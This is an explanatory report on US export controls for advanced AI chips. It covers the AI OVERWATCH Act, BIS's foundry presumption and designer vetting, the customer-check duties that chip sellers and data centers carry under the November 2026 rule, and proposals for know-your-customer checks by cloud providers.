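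The AI OVERWATCH Act has done much better. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 2 in January 2026, and in July Senate leaders put a version into their defense bill. In November the White House was taking part in the negotiations but had not endorsed the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include the act in the final defense bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet voted on that bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for decades.

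It is unclear whether the exemption for trusted companies has survived. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reprints the senator's summary of the Senate version. That summary lists four key provisions, and the exemption is not among them. Eastland doesn't mention it either. Both may have left it out because it attracted less attention than the restrictions on China, but exporters should read the final text before relying on the exemption.

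### The case for and against

FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by a group that favors a hard line on China, presents the exemption as a fast track for exports to allies and partners. On this view, Congress can be strict with China without slowing American companies elsewhere, and BIS's few officials can focus on doubtful buyers. American courts also have jurisdiction over American owners. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* notes that Washington would also benefit because allies could use the most powerful chips while Americans kept physical control of them.

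That last point is a disadvantage for allies. In other countries where chips need a license, the bill would give American companies the same advantage over local and German rivals that they already have in Malaysia. It would require BIS only to consider extending the program to allied countries. If foreign companies conclude that they can only rent from Americans, some will look for other suppliers.

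Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, argues against the three chip bills in the defense package. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US controls. He fears the same will happen with AI chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

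The satellite case is a reasonable warning, but it applies more to the restrictions in the bills than to the exemption, which would remove license requirements. The Huawei figures describe sales inside China, where Chinese suppliers would have grown under almost any American policy, so they are weak evidence about what a data center in Malaysia will buy.

The stronger objection is that the exemption would give a valuable status to companies that may only have to vouch for themselves. OSHA's experience with its program for exemplary workplaces suggests that some trusted companies will stop meeting the standard and that BIS may not notice. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring an outside audit instead of an attestation, and by refusing trusted status to any company that has recently broken export rules.

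The exemption would probably not solve G42's problem. A G42 subsidiary incorporated in Delaware would count as a United States person, and Emirati shareholders would not count toward the 10% cap, because the UAE is not a country of concern. But G42 is building mainly in the UAE, and a trusted company must not have most of its computing power abroad. An extension to allies would not help either, because the bill defines an allied country by the Country Group A list as it stood on 1 January 2026, six months before BIS added the UAE.

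## Foundries and vetted chip designers

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and, unlike a company that sells Nvidia processors, may not know what it is making. Its customer sends a design file and a description of the product, and the foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging company, often a separate firm in another country, then cuts the wafers into small rectangles called dies and mounts them, sometimes with memory, to make finished chips, which the foundry may never see.

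### TSMC's dies in a Huawei processor

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of China's leading AI processors, and found a die that TSMC had made. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC said it had not supplied the company since 2020. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after it found that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. According to estimates published in 2025, more than two million TSMC dies reached Huawei.

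In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, in a rule that added 14 companies in China and two in Singapore.

Since 2023, BIS had told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors depend on, probably needed a license. BIS (2025) concluded that this test was too weak, because chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to combine it with others in one package, much as Huawei's later 910C processor joins two dies. Some contracts also forbid a foundry to study its customer's design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how fast the chip will run.

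BIS therefore turned to facts that manufacturers can check themselves. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can work out with the packaging company how many transistors the finished chip contains.

### The presumption

Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that any "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" they ship is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. Logic chips process data rather than store it. The term covers those made with a "16/14 nanometer node" process or a newer one, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon. Foundries have made chips this way since the mid-2010s, so the presumption applies to the main processors in most new phones and laptops.

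A foundry that can't rebut the presumption must follow all the rules for AI chips, even if the chip is for a television. It can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS trusts, with its own transistor count if it packages the chip itself, or with a count from an approved packaging company. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a phone maker doesn't have to prove anything about the processors in its phones.

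### Approved designers

An approved designer is a company that BIS lists in Supplement No. 6 to Part 740 of the EAR. The designer gives the foundry a datasheet or other attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density. If the figures are below the limits for 3A090.a, the presumption no longer applies. If they are above the limits, the chip needs a license wherever other AI chips do, even though its designer is approved.

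BIS started the list with 33 companies, about three quarters of them American. They include Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing, Sony, Germany's Infineon, Taiwan's MediaTek, and Block, a payments company that also designs chips for mining bitcoin. Officials chose the 33 after looking at their compliance history, ownership, headquarters, ability to prevent diversion and past purchases of advanced chips.

Other designers can ask to join through an advisory opinion, as companies do for the UAE list. An applicant must describe its owners, its subsidiaries and any ties to governments or armed forces. It must also list the advanced chips it expects to design, with their performance and uses, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The committee that handles Validated End-User applications decides whether to approve the designer and can later suspend or revoke the status.

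Companies with an ultimate parent in a restricted country cannot join the list, because BIS thinks they could be heavily pressured to give foundries false figures. If a listed company changes hands, it must apply for a new listing, and the committee reviews it again on all the same grounds. This makes it harder to evade the controls by buying a company with a good record, provided that someone reports the sale.

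### Authorized designers

BIS also created a provisional status, called "authorized," for designers that officials have not yet vetted. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which include the United States, most of Europe, and partners such as Japan and South Korea. It may not be located in a restricted country or have an ultimate parent there. It must also agree to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry must report to BIS.

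At first, a designer that met these conditions did not have to apply for anything. After 13 April 2026, it would also have needed a pending application for approved status, and its authorized status would have ended 180 days after it applied. Six days before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies on the last day can therefore stay authorized until 29 June 2027.

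Because the 180 days run from the application, designers benefit from applying later. Read literally, the rule means that a designer that applied on 1 July 2026 and is still waiting for an answer will lose its status when the new date passes, while one that applies on 31 December will keep it for another six months.

### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

For each authorized designer, the foundry fills in a form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some concern whether the company is genuine, such as whether it lacks a website, has a phone number with a different country code from its address, or has far fewer employees in public records than it claims. Others cover ownership and staff, including whether senior engineers also work for a party on a US government restriction list. The rest concern the order, such as whether the quantity is too large for the customer's size, the price is above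 the market rate, or the payment comes from an uninvolved country. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag.

This form would probably expose a hastily created front company. Sophgo, an established company with real products, would have been harder to catch. Its Chinese headquarters would have kept it from becoming authorized anyway, so the form matters most for companies that look just as genuine but are based outside China, in Dublin for example.

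The foundry must send BIS a report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Each report includes the completed form, the designer's contact details, and the name, model number and quantity of every chip sold to the designer that is a 3A090.a chip or that the foundry must presume to be one. BIS gave this duty to foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many design them. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers.

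### Counting transistors

Under the January 2025 rule, a designer with neither status could still receive its chips without a license if a reliable company counted the transistors. The foundry could do this if it packaged the chip itself outside the restricted countries. Otherwise, the designer needed a count from one of 24 approved packaging companies, including ASE in Taiwan, Amkor, Samsung, Intel and TSMC. BIS and other agencies checked each company before listing it.

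The company that packages the chip must attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the chip has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text has no figure for 2028, though BIS presumably meant the 2027 limit to continue. For comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

The company estimates the count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding the results for all such dies in the package. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a die of 250 square millimeters counts as 25 billion and passes, but a package with two of these dies counts as 50 billion and fails. The estimate can be well above the true number, so for borderline dies the company may use design software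 to calculate a closer figure from the design file.

Transistor count is a crude measure of computing performance, and a large laptop processor can have more than 30 billion transistors without being much use for training AI models. But a customer can't easily lie about the count, because the manufacturer does it.

### What changed in November 2026

The presumption makes a foundry treat a chip as an AI chip, but the worldwide license requirement for AI chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. The foundry rule stayed in effect, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes, but lost much of its force. A foundry that knew nothing about a designer could then treat the designer's chip as an AI chip and still send it to Germany without a license, unless a company from a restricted country was behind the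 order.

The November 2026 rule closed this gap. National Law Review reports that sending a 3A090.a chip to any destination now requires a license if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight describes this requirement as a duty of foundries and packaging companies.

BIS also stopped accepting transistor counts for designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or the five newly controlled countries. These designers generally have to be approved or authorized. BIS wants to oversee companies in certain countries that use advanced chip factories elsewhere.

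Chinese designers can't become approved or authorized, so they seem to have no way left to show that an advanced chip is not an AI chip. Until November, TSMC could make a phone processor with 15 billion transistors for a company in Shenzhen if an approved company packaged it. Now TSMC apparently has to treat that processor as a data center chip and apply for a license.

According to Morrison Foerster, shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the old rules if they met certain conditions. The grace period doesn't help much with unfinished orders, because an advanced wafer usually spends about three months in the factory.

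### Three designers

The table shows where three designers stand if none of them is on the approved list yet.

| Designer | Can it become approved? | Can it be authorized? | Does a transistor count help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US start-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israeli company | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm | No | No | No, since November 2026 |

The American start-up can begin at once. It gives the foundry its details, and the foundry completes the form and starts sending reports. A start-up that works in secret may have no website, which is the first warning sign on the form, so the foundry will have to record why it is satisfied. If the chip is an AI accelerator with a TPP of 10,000, the start-up's authorized status exempts the foundry from the new worldwide license requirement, and the start-up can bring the finished chips into the United States. The start-up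 then has to apply for approval by the end of 2026 and get it within 180 days. That may be difficult for a young company, because officials consider how long an applicant has been buying advanced chips.

The Israeli company can't be authorized because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5. Holland & Knight expects designers in this position to face immediate disruption. If the company designs AI chips, the foundry needs a license even to ship them to a customer in Germany. The company could have applied for approval as early as January 2025, but it had little reason to do so once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

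Its position is less clear if it designs ordinary chips, such as processors for car cameras. Israel is in D:4, so according to National Law Review, a transistor count no longer helps. But BIS describes the change as applying to designers in countries where AI chips need a license, and Israel is exempt from that requirement because it is also in group A:6. The United Arab Emirates has been in A:5 since July, so an Emirati designer apparently can be authorized while an Israeli one can't.

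The Singapore subsidiary needed a license for AI chips even before November, because its ultimate parent is in China. It can no longer get ordinary advanced chips, such as a television processor, by using an approved packaging company. It would gain little by hiding its Chinese parent, since a truly Singaporean designer now also needs approval. A Chinese firm that wanted to deceive a foundry would do better to set up its front company in a country whose designers can be authorized.

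### Who benefits and who pays

The approved list rewards good conduct more directly than most of the chip rules, since officials consider an applicant's compliance record and can remove a company later. Authorized status depends mainly on a company's address, so a two-month-old company in Dublin can have it while a Tel Aviv company with twenty years of clean exports cannot. New companies from eligible countries therefore start under lenient rules, although a company with no record would normally start under strict ones. The quarterly reports and the 180-day limit are meant to make up for this, but BIS has already postponed the limit once.

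BIS learns less about a designer after approval because the foundry's reports stop. Applicants must sign an agreement to on-site reviews, but the original 33 companies apparently never had to. OSHA's program had the same weakness. The risk is small with Nvidia, whose products are well known, but larger with a company that designs custom chips for others, since its customers may have something to hide.

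Foundries do most of the paperwork. BIS expected the January 2025 rule to add 375 license applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, and estimated that the other submissions would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That seems too little time for a foundry that checks the answers on the vetting form.

Designers outside the favored countries are hurt more, because they may lose months of production while they wait. BIS noted in 2025 that the countries whose designers can be authorized account for the vast majority of foundry revenue, so the foundries lose much less. Some Chinese designers will probably move their orders to Chinese foundries such as SMIC, which would reduce TSMC's sales and leave US officials knowing less about what those designers make.

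TSMC tightened its own checks early in 2025. According to press reports, it dropped PowerAIR, a Singapore customer, after a review and told Chinese designers to use approved packaging companies for chips made with 16-nanometer or newer processes. SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, filed comments on the rule on 14 March 2025, BIS's deadline.

Designers seem to have been slow to seek approval. PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies*, a summary of the April 2026 extension, reports that BIS expected the extra months to bring 75 more applications. The November changes give designers a much stronger reason to apply, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS before the comment period ends. Israeli designers have an especially good case to make, since BIS could solve most of their problem by letting them have authorized status while it reviews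 their applications.

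## What chip sellers must find out about their customers

BIS gives foundries a form with 21 questions about the chip designers they serve. A company that sells finished chips or servers gets no such form and has to design its own check.

For most products, the customer check can be short. Under BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, an exporter may rely on what its customer says without verifying it, unless a red flag appears or the EAR expressly require more. If the exporter still has doubts after looking into a red flag, it should drop the sale or set out the facts for BIS in a license application.

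BIS has expanded the customer check for AI chips. In May 2025 it published eleven red flags for diversion, along with advice on what to ask new customers. The November 2026 rule added a legal duty to find out whom a data center serves.

### From the order to the running server

A seller usually starts by checking the names of the buyer, the end user and the shipper against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other registers, such as the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies. This search only finds listed companies that use their own names. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore treats a customer that shares an address with a listed party as a red flag. Some of these flags will be false alarms, because hundreds of unrelated firms can register at the office of one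 company-formation agent.

Next, the seller traces the customer's owners up to the ultimate parent. Public registers often show only the direct shareholders. If one is a company in the British Virgin Islands, the seller may have to ask the customer for documents to trace ownership further. BIS advises asking a new customer for its business license and checking when it was incorporated, since a company founded after the chip controls began in October 2022 may exist to get around them.

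The seller then asks what the customer will do with the chips. The customer may use them itself, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. A reseller should name the next buyer. BIS also recommends a signed end-user certificate that names everyone involved and rules out military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction.

Servers can be delivered to one place and installed in another, so the seller needs both addresses. A freight forwarder or mail center listed as the final recipient is probably not the real user, because it has no use for a rack of AI servers.

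The data center's capacity is harder to fake. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 servers need up to about 5 megawatts before cooling. If the data center named in the order has only 2 megawatts, most of the servers are going somewhere else. BIS advises sellers to get the data center's written confirmation that the end user may operate there and that the site has enough power, cooling and space. It also recommends visiting the site or using an independent auditor.

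The 2025 guidance advises extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. That threshold now looks too high, because about 95 H100 servers, which draw roughly 1 megawatt, are enough to exceed the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to companies from restricted countries.

The seller's duties continue after delivery. National Law Review (2026) advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would detect a later change in how a data center uses the chips. A seller might notice warranty claims or support requests from an unexpected country, but it cannot see who logs in to use the chips. Katten recommends contracts that let the seller audit the customer, suspend deliveries and end the agreement. The seller must also keep its records for five years.

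The table sorts BIS's eleven red flags by what the seller is checking.

| What the seller checks | Red flags in the May 2025 guidance |
|---|---|
| Purchase history | The customer bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or bought far more afterward |
| Identity | Little or no presence online, or a website whose English version differs suspiciously from the others; an address shared with a listed party; an end user whose address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company |
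| Headquarters and installation address | The seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or where the chips will be installed |
| Delivery | A home address for more chips than one person could use; a recipient such as a bank or freight forwarder with no need for them; a purchaser in a country that requires a license |
| Data center and its users | The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space; a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China |

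Some of these flags are much stronger evidence than others. Demand for AI chips rose everywhere after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so most honest AI companies also bought their first advanced chips after October 2022. Suppose 2% of a seller's new customers are fronts for Chinese buyers, and that 95% of the fronts and 60% of the honest customers bought no advanced chips before that date. A customer with no earlier purchases then has a 3% chance of being a front, up from 2%. Now suppose that half the fronts but only 2% of the honest customers refuse to identify their ultimate parent company. A customer that refuses then has a 34% chance of being a front. A seller that gives every flag the same weight will waste time investigating honest start-ups.

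### The data center's own customers

A seller needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center exceeds, or will exceed, the November limit. To show that it did not know this, the seller must follow Note 3 to section 744.24 of the EAR. National Law Review describes this duty as two layers deep.

The seller must obtain enough information about the data center's own customer checks to show whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. The seller must also be able to give this information to BIS. The duty applies worldwide, so a Texas server maker must ask these questions even if the data center is in Ireland and needs no license for ordinary business.

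If the Irish data center says that its customer list is confidential, its refusal to answer is a red flag that "presumptively" gives the seller knowledge of the forbidden use. If the seller then ships without a license before resolving the matter, BIS can treat it as having known that the data center served restricted customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that sellers can no longer treat missing information as evidence that they need no license.

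A customer's unwillingness to discuss the end use was a warning sign long before this, and it comes first in BIS's general list of red flags. But before November, officials had to infer from the circumstances that a seller had deliberately avoided the facts. Now the burden is on the seller. It might still defend itself by proving that the data center had no restricted customers, but BIS has not explained what would rebut the presumption.

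The presumption applies whether the data center is hiding something or is unable to answer, for example because local law forbids it to share its customers' details.

It is also unclear how much information is enough. A data center could hand over its screening procedures, a summary of the results or the full customer list. Many data centers will resist sharing the list, because a distributor that also rents out servers could use it to poach their customers. An independent auditor could instead check the list and report to the seller only the restricted customers and how much computing power they receive. BIS accepted auditors in place of site visits in its 2025 guidance, but it has not said whether an auditor's report satisfies Note 3.

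In its explanation of the rule, BIS extended the control to customers outside the restricted countries who train AI models for a company in one of those countries. If a Dublin consulting firm rents servers to build a model for a client in Hangzhou, the data center's records may show only an Irish firm with Irish owners. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centers may have to change their contracts to learn about their customers' clients.

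### Ownership, control and the 50 percent rule

Ownership is a share in a company, while control is the power to decide what it does. A founder with 15% of the shares can control a company if those shares carry most of the votes. A lender can control a company if the loan contract lets it choose the managers. An investor with 40% may have no control if another investor holds the other 60%.

Most of the chip rules depend on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS also published a rule based on ownership, the Affiliates Rule, on 30 September 2025, but it is not in force. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), it would extend license requirements to foreign companies owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. These include parties on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, and some that the Treasury has sanctioned.

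Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) compares the Affiliates Rule to the Treasury's 50 percent rule for sanctions. Under the Treasury's method, if a sanctioned company owns 60% of a holding company, the holding company's investments count in full. If the holding company owns half of another firm, that firm is therefore covered, even though the sanctioned company's indirect share of it is only 30%.

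On 10 November 2025, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China, which in return suspended restrictions on its exports of rare earth minerals (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). BIS later extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). It has not changed the rule's text or dealt with the public comments, and the rule will return automatically unless BIS acts.

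The Affiliates Rule also added a red flag that requires an exporter to find out what share of a customer a listed owner holds. Crowell & Moring believes this duty still applies despite the suspension. But the duty is probably on hold too, because BIS's extension also suspends the rule's changes to part 732 of the EAR, which contains the list of red flags. A careful seller would ask about ownership anyway, since the answer may matter again in January.

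The table applies the tests to three German companies, none of which is on a government list itself. Each could buy chips or rent computing power from a data center.

| Owners of the German company | License to buy AI chips because of its ultimate parent? | License under the 50 percent rule, if it returns? | Must a data center's checks pick it up under Note 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted company in Hangzhou, 100% | Yes | No | Yes |
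| Two Chinese companies on the Entity List, 30% and 25%; German investors, 45% | Probably not | Yes, because together they own 55% | Yes |
| A Shanghai fund, 20%, which also appoints the chief executive; German investors, 80% | Unclear | No | Yes |

The last company's status is unclear because it isn't settled how much weight control carries in deciding who an ultimate parent is. If control is enough, as Holland & Knight's reading suggests, the Shanghai fund could be the company's ultimate parent with a fifth of its shares.

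The 50 percent rule would add less for AI chips than for other goods, because a listed Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needs a license to buy AI chips if its parent is in China. The rule would matter mainly when several listed companies together own at least half of the buyer, or when the listed owner is outside the restricted countries.

Note 3 is the broadest because it sets no minimum share. Read literally, it would require a data center to report that a publicly traded customer has one shareholder in Shanghai with ten shares. BIS has not provided a cutoff, so sellers and data centers will need to choose a sensible one. They could ask about every owner with 10% or more and anyone who can appoint directors or veto major decisions, whatever their share.

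### Customer checks as a license condition for China

BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China requires the buyer to check its own customers as a condition of case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet the rule's limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, though the MI325X's TPP of 20,919 is only just under the limit. An applicant that doesn't provide the required certifications, or commit to providing them before export, faces a presumption of denial.

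Covington (2026) covers nine certifications. The exporter must describe the Chinese recipient's user screening and physical security, and name the intended remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.

A recipient that rents out computing power (IaaS) also may not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license unless BIS agrees. It must keep forbidden parties from using any algorithm trained on the chips, even over the internet. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition on weights would bar it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s without BIS's permission.

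The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders or use up foundry capacity that American buyers need. H200 shipments to China and Macau are capped at half of the US total. American buyers are moving to newer chips, so US shipments of the H200 will eventually stop growing, and so will the cap.

The US laboratory that tests the chips before export may test only a representative sample, which it chooses itself. The test can reveal that a chip is faster than the exporter claimed, but not who will use it.

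BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate." The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) questions whether anyone can enforce safeguards that look adequate on paper. That doubt is reasonable because the most important conditions depend on what a Chinese company does inside its own data centers, which US officials cannot inspect without China's cooperation.

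The US government and Nvidia also disagreed over the conditions. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Washington was willing to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s. Nvidia had not accepted the customer-check requirement as drafted. According to Capacity, Nvidia said it was only an intermediary and could not accept the conditions on its own. Nvidia had a point, since ByteDance would have to do the screening while Nvidia, as the license holder, could be blamed for ByteDance's failures.

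By mid-May the United States had reportedly approved Nvidia H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026). Lenovo and Foxconn had approval as distributors. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports that no chips had arrived, partly because of security concerns in Beijing. Nobody had yet tested whether the conditions work.

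### Three difficult orders

A Dutch distributor receives an order for 800 H100s from a Polish integrator, a company that builds chips into complete servers. The integrator plans to sell the servers to a data center in Spain. The chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so this order alone could take the data center over the November limit if it rented all of them to a single Chinese company.

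The distributor needs information about the data center's customer checks but has no contract with the data center, so it has to get the information through the integrator. The integrator may fear that the distributor will sell to the data center directly next time. The two companies could agree that the data center will send its records to an auditor, or the integrator could collect the records under a contract that forbids the distributor from approaching the data center.

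The integrator needs the same records, because its own sale to Spain is a reexport. Building the chips into a Polish server doesn't exempt the sale from US export controls, even if controlled US parts make up only a small share of the server. BIS has removed that exemption for sellers who have reason to know of a forbidden data center use anywhere in the supply chain.

The order is harder to judge if the integrator wants the chips for stock. The distributor can't check a data center that hasn't been identified yet, and BIS treats an unknown installation address as a red flag. The distributor could sell the chips in small batches and release each batch only when the integrator has named the data center and supplied its records. That would be inconvenient for an integrator that keeps stock so it can deliver quickly.

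A Swiss broker orders 64 servers with eight H100s each for a company in Kraków founded five months ago. The company has no website, and its address is a law office. The 512 chips are two thirds of the November limit, but the seller can't clear the order on size alone, because the limit applies to everything a data center provides and these servers may join others already there.

The company may still be genuine, since every AI start-up is new at some point and many use a lawyer's address at first. Its founders should be able to name their investors, show a lease with a data center and explain who will use the computing power. The seller should contact the data center, using contact details it found independently, and ask whether the company is allowed to operate there and whether 650 kilowatts are available.

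If the answers are good, the seller could ship eight servers and visit them before shipping the rest. If the broker won't identify the investors or the data center, the seller should refuse the sale. Katten warns that opaque reseller and broker arrangements can trigger the license requirement even in an allied country.

A data center in Ireland wants more chips and sends the seller its customer records. One customer is an AI laboratory in Singapore that was a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company until it was spun off last year. The Shenzhen company kept 10% of the shares. Its founder, who lives in Shenzhen, bought 45%, and investors in Singapore own the rest.

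Formally, no company in China is the laboratory's parent. Even if the 50 percent rule were in force and the Shenzhen company were on the Entity List, the rule wouldn't cover the laboratory, because the founder's own shares would count only if he were listed too. But people and companies in China together own 55% of the laboratory, so the data center has to report this in its checks under Note 3. BIS wrote Note 3 to stop companies from avoiding the rule in this way, "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs."

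If the data center rents the laboratory more than the permitted amount, the cautious course for the seller is to apply for a license or ask BIS for an advisory opinion before selling the data center more chips. The seller should also ask whether the laboratory still uses the Shenzhen company's engineers or trains models for that company. A complete sale to an unrelated Singapore fund would be different, provided the records show who paid and who now appoints the managers.

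### Can a seller verify what it is told?

One objection to these duties is that a seller mostly collects other people's statements. A data center reports what its customers have said about their owners, and the seller files the report. For example, if data centers identify 60% of the customers with hidden Chinese owners and 90% of data centers pass on what they find, sellers that only read the reports will learn of at most 54% of such customers. A data center that knowingly serves a forbidden customer can leave that customer out of its report.

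Sellers also have a commercial reason not to investigate customers too closely. A distributor that rejects an order for 1,000 H100s loses a sale worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps to a competitor that asked fewer questions.

But the EAR don't require the seller to be right about its customer. A seller that has obtained the records, followed up on contradictions and found no sign of a restricted customer can argue that it lacked knowledge, even if the data center deceived it. The objection is therefore better evidence that these checks will miss some diversion than that they are unfair to sellers.

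A seller can check some facts without relying on the customer's honesty, by looking up the date of incorporation, checking that the building has enough power, and counting the servers on a visit. These checks work well against a front company set up in a hurry, which may have a convincing website but no 5-megawatt data center. They are much weaker against a real data center that serves a hidden customer, which is the problem BIS wrote Note 3 to solve.

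Written answers are still useful when a data center is willing to lie. The EAR forbid false statements to BIS in connection with an export, including statements made through another person, so a data center that gives its supplier a false customer report risks committing its own violation. Investigators who later become suspicious can also compare the report with payment records or login data. Before November, a data center could avoid both risks by saying nothing.

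BIS could make the duty work better by publishing a standard questionnaire for data centers, as it did for foundries. An honest data center could then answer the same questions for every supplier, and sellers would know when they had asked enough. BIS could also let data centers send it their customer lists directly. By comparing the lists, BIS could notice patterns that no single seller could see, such as one small company in Singapore renting servers from six data centers.

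## Customer checks by cloud providers

A chip seller's file on a data center can't show who uses the chips unless the data center knows its customers. Cloud providers have usually asked new customers for little more than an email address and a means of payment. In 2023 and 2024, researchers and the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to find out more.

### What a provider can see

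| Information | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment | Who opened the account, and which bank or card pays | Whether the customer is a front for someone else |
| Chip type and chip-hours | The most computing the customer could have done | What the customer computed |
| Size and wiring of the cluster | Whether the order suits the training of a large model | Whether the customer really trains one |
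| Log-in addresses and volume of data traffic | Where the customer appears to connect from | The real location, if the customer connects through a server elsewhere |

Chip-hours are the most useful of these because providers bill by them and so record them carefully. An H100 performs at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour on 16-bit numbers. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, so it can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The true figure is often less than half that, since the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

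Chips that train a large model exchange results constantly, so the customer needs one big cluster with fast connections. A company that only runs a finished model can often use many small groups of chips. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, observes in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist 2024) that a customer with 20,000 H100s on a high-speed network is probably not hosting an ordinary website.

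Providers usually can't see a customer's code, data or model. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that cloud contracts promise privacy, and that some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. A provider may therefore infer that a customer is training a large model without knowing whether the model is for drug discovery or weapons research.

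### How a check could run

Egan and Heim adapt their customer check from banking. The provider first collects the customer's registered name, proof of incorporation, address, tax number and list of directors, then checks these details against government registers and sanctions lists. Next, it finds the individuals who own at least a quarter of the company or control it in some other way. It also asks what the computing power is for and whether the customer will rent any of it to others.

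After opening the account, the provider watches for changes. If a customer says it will run a customer-service chatbot on 200 chips, then asks for a single cluster of 5,000, the provider should ask why before it delivers. It keeps records of the customers it accepts and those it refuses, and reports any that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile include customers with unclear funding, links to a country of concern, or requests for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

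### Egan and Heim's moving threshold

Janet Egan, then at Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that cloud providers run full checks only on customers whose total computing, counted in operations, passed a threshold. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which would have affected only a handful of developers.

Heim and Egan's December 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order on AI. A customer would need at least 28 million H100-hours to reach it, equivalent to 10,000 chips running at full speed for 117 days. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost $70 million.

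Customers who spend this much usually negotiate with a sales team and reserve chips in advance, so the provider has time to check them. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to fall far below or well above the threshold. For the few in between, they proposed warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of it. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

They also suggested combining this with light identity checks for every cloud customer. This would create two compliance tiers, and a customer would move into the stricter one by renting enough, whatever its past conduct.

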